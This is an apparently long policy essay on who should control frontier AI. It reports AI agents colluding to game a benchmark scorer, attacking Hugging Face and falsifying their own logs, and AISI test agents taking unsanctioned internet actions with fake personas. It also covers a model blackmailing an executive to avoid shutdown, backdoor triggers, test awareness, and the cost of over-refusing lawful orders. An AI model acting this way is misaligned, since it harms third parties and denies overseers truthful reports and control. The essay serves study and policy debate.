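An agency with the weights could train the model further on its own documents, teach it to follow the agency's chain of command and make it refuse less. It could also run as many tests as it liked. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out that an institution can pause, copy and question a model in ways it can't with a human officer.

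The agency would find it harder to know what else the new training had changed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a security class. An agency that trained a model to stop refusing might also change other behaviour unintentionally, and might not notice until the model was in use.

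A model may also behave better in tests than in use. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that translates part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its translations suggested that two Claude models suspected they were being tested more often than their written answers showed. When one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, the translation indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The translations are incomplete, but anybody who read only the model's answers would have missed that sign. A thief could try to build a similar tool, but would probably lack the developer's training data. The three teams that found the hidden aim in Anthropic's auditing exercise had that data as well as the weights.

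Ordinary testing is least useful against deliberate sabotage. Suppose someone had trained the model to misbehave whenever its input contained a secret phrase of six words, each from a list of 10,000. There would be 10²⁴ possible phrases, and an agency that tested a billion a second would need about 32 million years to try them all. Examining the model's weights might reveal the trigger sooner, but nobody can yet guarantee that it would.

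The saboteur could be the developer, if it left an altered copy for thieves to find. The CIA planted altered technology for Soviet spies in the early 1980s, after a KGB officer gave France a list of the Western technology they were trying to get. Gus Weiss, a White House official who helped plan the operation, later wrote that the Soviets got doctored computer chips and flawed turbines. A service that stole a model could compare its answers with those of the public version, but this would not reveal a trigger that nobody had set off.

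### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents (models that work through many steps unaided) tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in.

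The fullest outside account of what happened is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate through a shared software store. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

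Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents therefore began working together to fool it. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR later concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. At least one agent refused to take part and described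 the activity as malicious, according to a passage a reader quoted under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained entries showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but an agency that relied on a system's logs to judge whether an operation had succeeded could be misled, like a scorer that accepted a stolen flag.

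METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. One LessWrong commenter called the terms too restrictive and wanted access like that given to US transport accident investigators. The 7% figure is therefore rough, but the main account is better supported, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts and OpenAI had no obvious reason to help exaggerate the failure.

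### The UK institute's runs

Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw agents exceed their orders in a smaller test. It ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
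| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

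AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, the agent concluded that it could not solve the challenge within the rules because the prompt was badly set up. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge. AISI does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

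Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would overstep elsewhere. A single agent took most of these actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### What an agency could expect

An intelligence agency would probably use a seized model in conditions closer to these tests than to ordinary commercial use. It would give the model difficult targets and internet access, without the developer's filters. But it could write clearer orders and watch the model more closely than AISI did. Neither test involved a stolen or retrained model, so neither measures how often such a model would overstep.

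Even rare disobedience would matter to an agency that used the system often. If the system exceeded its orders in 1% of operations, an agency that ran 300 operations would have about a 95% chance of at least one such incident. A single incident might damage a neutral country's network or expose a secret operation. AISI noticed its own incident because the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off a security alert.

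In both tests, the agents overstepped while trying to complete their assigned tasks, rather than turning against their operators. Graves describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that came closer to the latter. Claude, working in a fictional company's email account, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in such simulations, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. It later reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so developers can reduce this behaviour, at least in situations they think to test.

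A system that analyses intelligence could mislead an agency in a less dramatic way, through its choice of which reports to mention and which to leave out. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "co-workers" would help draft key judgments within a couple of years. Graves compares the position of such a system to that of Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union while helping his service decide what to believe about that country. An AI system would not need a motive like Philby's to distort an agency's view, and analysts who saw only its summary might not notice what was missing.

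### Refusal as a military risk

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic partly because of evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this fear reasonable.

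The evidence for such a serious fear was thin, since refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention do not show that Claude would fail in combat. The general concern is still sound, because a commander cannot easily predict which lawful requests a model will misclassify as unlawful. An agency that had seized the model would also have to fix such mistakes without the developer's help.

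Suppose an agency gives a system 10,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful. If the system refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, it will prevent nine abuses and obstruct about 100 legitimate tasks. The officers using it will see more than nine in ten refusals as mistakes and will want a way to override them, but the people those nine unlawful orders would have harmed have good reason to want the refusals kept.

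### Refusal as protection for citizens

People's refusals to obey orders have stopped coups, as in Moscow in 1991, and saved protesters, as in Leipzig in 1989. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry that governments will replace the people who might refuse with "AI henchmen", systems that obey their superiors even when this means breaking the law. A human official may refuse out of conscience or because a court could punish them personally, but a court can't send an AI system to prison.

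*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders the navy's SEAL Team Six to kill a political rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse. The essay also describes a less visible abuse, in which a tax agency's AI picks political opponents for audits and leaves no record of that decision. A court would have little evidence of discrimination to examine.

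Suing the government afterwards may not help either. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Today the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages for the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. The medical staff would have acted on a false note, so if the state had strong immunity from lawsuits, nobody would have to pay.

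Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

### Which orders should a system refuse?

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in sensitive government work should serve their superiors only within the law. An agent would refuse an illegal order, such as one to spy on a judge without a warrant. It would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order, such as one to find a fugitive. The researchers mainly have in mind AI agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, but they expect that a legal definition would have to cover weaker systems too.

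O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would start by requiring systems to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, since obeying every minor rule could make a system useless. They also doubt that a system should avoid everything that might be unlawful, because the law is often uncertain. They care most about systems that carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and imprisonment.

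Existing law may also miss harms that only machines can cause. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. An officer who reads one public post does little damage, but a system that reads everyone's posts could build a file on the whole population, and a law-following system would do so if no law forbade it.

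### Who decides what is lawful?

O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. A system that relied on its own reading of the law might act on a conclusion that almost no lawyer shared. They find it more appealing for the system to predict what a court would decide. In making that prediction, the system would have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing the judge or asking the president for a pardon.

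This works badly for intelligence agencies, because many rules that bind the executive branch rarely or never come before a court. The executive interprets those rules itself, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002 that office advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner would not violate the US law against torture. The government later withdrew the advice. A system that treated the office's opinions as binding would have had no legal objection to waterboarding in 2002, while one that tried to predict a court's decision might have refused to assist.

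A president could object that such a refusal takes away his power to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against this objection, but that it is serious enough to need more work. If the courts had the last word instead, one judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every government system at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes first to a panel of district judges picked at random from around the country.

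### When the state rewrites the law

A system that follows the law protects people much less once a ruler controls the law. On 30 June 1934 Hitler began having dozens of rivals and former allies killed. His cabinet, which could make laws without parliament, declared the killings lawful on 3 July. A system that followed German law might have refused to help at first, but after that decree it would have had much less reason to refuse the next time.

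O'Keefe and colleagues trust the law because, in a republic, elected representatives make it and independent judges can strike it down. That is a good reason to prefer the law to a company's private values, but it does not apply in a state that has shut down its parliament and replaced its judges. In China, a system that followed the National Intelligence Law would have to help the intelligence services.

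A designer could instead make the system keep following the old law. But a system tied permanently to the law of Alabama in 1950 would keep enforcing racial segregation on buses. A narrower option would protect only a few basic principles, as Germany's 1949 constitution does by forbidding amendments that affect human dignity. Someone would still have to choose those principles and decide when a new law violated them.

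An agency with the model's weights might not need to change the law, because it could try to train the law-following behaviour out of the model. A law-following design protects citizens only if somebody outside the agency can check which version of the model it is using. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could withhold money for AI agents until the government proves that the agents follow the law.

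### Does a refusing system leave policy to its maker?

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post about the dispute with Anthropic, quoted by MeriTalk, that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If AI systems' refusals all reflected their developers' views, a few companies could block policies an elected government had lawfully adopted.

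O'Keefe and colleagues share some of this concern. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its images more varied. They argue that the law is a more legitimate source of limits than a developer's values, because it comes from public institutions and has recognised ways of settling disputes.

A law-following system would have given each side in the Pentagon dispute only part of what it wanted. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", which such a system would in principle provide. It would not enforce Anthropic's two limits on uses that the law allowed. But it could refuse an order that the Pentagon considered lawful, which would reopen the argument over who decides.

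The maker would also keep some influence, because it would train the system to recognise unlawful orders. Military academies have a similar influence over officers, and few people would say that an academy is setting policy when one of its graduates refuses to shoot prisoners. But officers from the same academy often disagree, while copies of the same model will tend to give the same answer. If the maker has taught the model to misjudge an order, thousands of copies could misjudge it at once.

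## Who should control dangerous AI systems?

If the people who train an AI system decide which orders it will refuse, it matters who those people are and who can overrule them. The five main proposals are private companies under ordinary law, private companies that need a licence, public ownership, an intelligence or defence agency, and an international body. Whoever is in charge has to protect the system from theft, avoid abusing it, prevent accidents and answer to the public. The ratings in this table are judgements.

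| Controller | Resists theft | Resists abuse by the holder | Prevents accidents | Answers to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under general law | Poor against leading states | Fair, because rivals and courts limit each company | Poor, because the law mostly acts after the harm | Fair, through lawsuits and the press |
| Companies under a licensing regulator | Fair, if the licence sets security standards | Good, if the regulator is independent | Good, if the regulator has its own experts | Good, if it publishes its decisions |
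| Public ownership | Fair | Poor, because the owner also runs the police | Fair | Good on paper, often poor in practice |
| Intelligence or defence agency | Fair | Very poor | Fair for hacking, poor for the rest | Very poor |
| International body | Uncertain | Good while its members balance one another, very poor if one takes over | Good, if it has no rivals | Poor |

Licensing is the best option, mainly because someone other than the system's holder judges the system before its release. It loses that advantage if the regulator takes orders from an agency that wants the system for itself.

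### Who decides in the United States now

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. President Trump has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements.

The first of these arrangements, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), was issued on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to give the government early access to models that the NSA labels "covered", for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". Officials may also help choose those partners. The NSA's director applies the label in consultation with officials who include the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The order concerns only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

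Trump nearly signed a version with a 90-day review in May, but dropped it over concerns that the delay would hurt American developers competing with China, according to the think tank CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Officials reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether a developer who takes part may also share a model with foreign governments. Outsiders also don't know which companies have joined, and the NSA's deputy director did not name them when he discussed the programme in August, Defense One reported.

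Critics say the programme is voluntary only in name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls it a de facto licensing regime. The post cites the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

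The order rules out compulsory licensing, and Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed it without authority from Congress. Developers can therefore legally decline, but they have seen the Commerce Department shut down a product in an afternoon, so declining carries an unwritten risk.

The second arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The commitments are not legally binding, though Trump called them "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026).

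On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he has renamed "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, leads the group. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October.

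Clayton has said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". He is considering requiring developers to report accidents, after Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website during tests. The force gave Michael the job of designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Michael wrote the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic, so the company may have to report its mistakes to him.

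Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a civilian regulator works. But he is now a spy chief, and his job is to get the intelligence agencies what they need, which includes these models.

On 5 November the Justice Department added its own task force, which is supposed to work with Clayton to keep foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democrats, who have just won majorities in Congress, will investigate the AI companies' conduct over the past two years. Congress could also pass a bill to settle who decides, but Trump could veto it.

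### Private companies under general law

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues for leaving AI with private companies. He says competition is how people discover which products and methods work. A government that owned AI companies, or held large stakes in them, would have to decide which firms to support and which technical ideas to pursue. He says officials would do this for political reasons, and competition would suffer. He prefers laws that apply to every business, and broad taxes if the public should share the profits.

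Private ownership also gives some protection against the state. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because, unlike a government department, it was a separate organisation with its own money and lawyers. And as long as several companies have similar models, none of them can use its own to dominate the others.

Ordinary law applies to AI accidents. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company can't pay more than it has, a limit the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Preventing that harm is worth up to $50 billion to the public. If the company is worth $2 trillion, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so preventing the harm is worth only $20 billion to them. They would reject a precaution that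 cost $30 billion, even though the public would gain from it.

A company pays for its own security, but if a foreign intelligence service steals its model's weights and uses them to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on other people. RAND's researchers also doubted that any company could stop a leading state from stealing weights without help from its own government.

Thierer could answer that governments have usually exaggerated the dangers of new technology, and that there has not yet been a trillion-dollar AI accident. Those are fair reasons not to base policy on the $5 trillion example alone. They are less convincing for smaller accidents, because companies working under general law caused all the ones in 2026.

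### Companies under a licensing regulator

Under licensing, companies keep their models but need a regulator's permission to release them, and perhaps to train them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something close to this on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline for a law would require:

- a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
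- independent tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The rule on internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and a licence that applied only to the finished product would not have prevented that.

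California may act before Congress. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from four outside experts. The recommendations would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and would cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would license the auditors who test models, and might choose which auditor tests which company. The plan is not yet law, but Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state is well placed to pass it, because the incoming governor supports it and the companies could not move all their researchers elsewhere within months.

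A stricter law would also need a better definition of an incident. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's current threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

A state regulator can make a company improve its security, but it has no intelligence service to warn it who is trying to break in.

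Opponents of licensing worry most about the power it gives the government over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a developer earns nothing from a new model until the government approves it. Officials could start by asking for reasonable safety evidence and later demand that the model stop criticising the president. Anthropic's promise of early access during the June shutdown makes this fear realistic. Published standards, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. The present system gives officials similar influence without any of these safeguards.

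Companies can also gain too much power over the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX airliner, and did not fully understand the plane's new flight-control system. The system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. AI regulators would depend on companies even more, because few outsiders know how to test a frontier model. A METR employee told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, which can stop working with them. The proposal to let the state assign auditors is meant to remove that pressure.

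Amodei has an interest in licensing too. Anthropic can afford tests and delays that might ruin a smaller competitor, and it can try to influence which models the law restricts. According to the journalist Spencer Ackerman, Anthropic has promoted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage.

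### Public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), Ackerman argues that the government should take over the AI companies without paying for them. He objects that a few rich men control something they themselves describe as a possible weapon of mass destruction, and says the public should not have to trust them. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If Hubinger is right, a private company is risking everyone's life, though most people have no vote on its board. The public still has to guess whether the companies are dangerous or merely advertising, even if his estimate is wrong. Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty, meaning who has the final say in a country.

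Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder version, in which the government would own half of each large AI company. Thierer reports that Trump administration officials have also held early talks with AI companies about buying stock or taking a share of their profits. A minority stake would bring in money without necessarily giving the public any control over the models.

Whatever its legal chances, confiscation would give the models to the president. Ackerman objects that the companies are "embedding" themselves in the security state, but a nationalised developer could be embedded there far more deeply. He presumably has in mind a left-wing government that would use AI differently, but that government could lose the next election and leave its successor a complete set of frontier models, with no private owner to refuse an order.

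The United States has owned a dangerous technology through a civilian body before. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilian commissioners, and gave it control of the bomb factories and a monopoly on bomb material. This took atomic weapons away from the army, which had built them and whose wartime laboratory had failed to stop the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. The Senate had to confirm the commissioners, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw their work.

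The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote atomic energy and also protect people from it. In the 1950s, while it was testing bombs in Nevada, it repeatedly assured people living downwind that the fallout would not harm them. In 1990 Congress apologised and offered payments to those who had later developed certain cancers. Congress had already abolished the commission in 1974 and given the regulation of nuclear power to a new agency with no role in promoting it, because lawmakers had come to see the two jobs as incompatible. A state AI company would have the same conflict if the officials who wanted results from it also decided whether its systems were safe.

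### An intelligence or defence agency

The usual argument is that an intelligence agency should oversee frontier models, and few people argue openly that it should own them. Fatima Faisal Khan, one of several experts quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*, writes that early access gives national security agencies "visibility they have long lacked".

Intelligence agencies have advantages that a new regulator would take years to acquire. Their staff already have clearances, so a developer can show them a dangerous result without making it public. They have secure computers and experts in finding software flaws. They also know what other states are doing. A civilian auditor can establish that a model found a certain flaw, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know that Chinese hackers are already using it. An agency that watches foreign spies can also warn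 a company that an engineer or supplier may be working for a foreign state, which no safety regulator could do.

The government also has reason to worry about depending on private suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, calls AI a technology the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from" in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that strong state control is inevitable because states have always taken charge of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and AI agents that attack companies without orders are such a threat. But he warns against leaving frontier AI to intelligence agencies or political appointees, and wants security measures that spread some of the power.

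Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects to the NSA as overseer because the June order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers and journalists cannot get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. Hickok accepts that a classified test keeps foreign states from learning which attacks the government can detect. But a small developer could spend a year building a model without knowing whether the NSA would put it on the list.

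The government could keep the test secret and still tell developers whether to expect a review. The Tech Policy Press article *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing a rough screen based on a model's abilities or the computing power behind it. That would address much of the secrecy problem, but not the NSA's conflict of interest.

On 5 June, three days after the order on testing, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the NSA finds that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, it has a reason to limit everyone else's access and keep its own. Doing so may well be right for public safety, but outsiders would have no way to tell whether that was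 the agency's reason.

Dean Ball, who drafted most of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, became one of the best-known critics of the arrangement. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Ball objected on a podcast to secret tests and to placing oversight in the intelligence agencies, and said a government monopoly could lead to "very scary outcomes". His warning needs some discounting because he announced on 18 June, around the time of the podcast, that he was joining OpenAI (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*), one of the companies that the NSA would oversee.

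But Ball had described a related problem in March, before he took the job, in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. He said that Pentagon officials under both Biden and Trump had accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. As he understood it, the policy changed because Michael reviewed the contracts in autumn 2025 and found the limits too onerous. The public learned of the change only because Anthropic fought it. If a secret agency oversees AI, the public depends on the judgement of whoever runs it and may not hear when a successor decides differently.

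#### EternalBlue

The NSA has had one very costly failure in safeguarding dangerous software. The agency found a flaw in Windows file sharing and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. An attacker could use the tool without a password or any mistake by the computer's owner. According to *The Washington Post*, the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

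A group called the Shadow Brokers then got hold of the tool, EternalBlue. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The health service estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which cost more than $10 billion by the White House's estimate.

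Computer owners had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry struck, and many didn't, so the damage was partly their fault. It would have been worse if the NSA had kept the flaw secret. The agency said in 2015 that it had told manufacturers about more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first.

The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tool. Around the same time, the FBI found that an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had taken huge quantities of secret material home over about 20 years, though prosecutors never charged him with giving it to anyone. The CIA also lost hacking tools. WikiLeaks published a large collection of them in 2017, and an internal CIA report concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if a foreign state had stolen the tools and not published them.

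EternalBlue was easier to steal than the weights of a frontier model because it was a small program. But an agency that uses a model to look for flaws will soon have many small tools like EternalBlue. And if the model itself were stolen, no patch could disable the thief's copy. Microsoft had to fix only one flaw after EternalBlue was stolen, but after the theft of a model, every software company would have to find and fix the flaws in its products before the thief found them.

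The NSA's record weakens the claim that moving the models into a secret agency would make them safe. It doesn't prove that the NSA would guard a model worse than OpenAI or Anthropic would, since private companies suffer thefts too. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target. A spy who got into the NSA's testing programme might learn about all the leading models at once.

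The NSA's knowledge would be most useful to an overseer that did not itself want to use the AI system. The NSA could advise a civilian regulator on theft and foreign attacks and run the classified part of the tests, while the regulator made and published the decision. The regulator would need a few staff with security clearances to check the NSA's advice.

### An international body

All four of those arrangements leave a dangerous system under one country's control, and other countries have reason to fear that. The Baruch Plan was the boldest attempt to avoid the same problem with atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

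Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. It would license harmless uses and inspect countries for secret projects. States that broke the rules would face immediate punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had.

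Much of this came from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, two American officials. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because the same plants could make fuel or bombs. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, anyone else who built one would clearly be breaking the rules. The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries. A state could still seize the plants on its own soil, but the others would see it happen and have plants of their own.

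The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. On 19 June its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

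Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. It would also have removed the veto over punishment, so a body in which the United States had more support could have punished the Soviet Union. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Better terms might not have changed the result, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December, a few days before the vote.

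Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar body for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other such projects and share the benefits. Like Acheson and Lilienthal, they would put the dangerous work in a single organisation so that any other project was plainly illegal. Having only one developer would also end the race to build advanced AI, which pressures developers to skip precautions.

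OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a weaker body the same year in *Governance of superintelligence*. It would be similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Companies would keep their most powerful models and submit to inspections and audits. Governments would find this easier to accept, but it would protect them less, because a state that expelled the inspectors would still have the models.

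The greatest difficulty with a single international developer is that a member state could seize it. A state that took over an AI laboratory could copy the model's weights in about a day, leaving the others little time to respond, whereas a state that took over a uranium plant in 1946 would still have needed months to make a bomb. Spreading the data centres among several countries would help only if no host had a complete model it could run alone. An international staff would also give many intelligence services a chance to place someone inside. Even if the body kept power balanced among its members, it would be remote from the public, because citizens who disliked its decisions could vote only for a government that had one voice among many.

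An international body would have some advantages over Baruch's authority. A small number of companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start with them instead of every uranium deposit in the world. But the two states that matter most have not proposed giving up anything.

### The US–China talks

In late September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which the White House said would take place by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's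 Treasury Secretary* reported that he told Americans to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both sides understand the new statement as Bessent does, it extends that agreement to other weapons.

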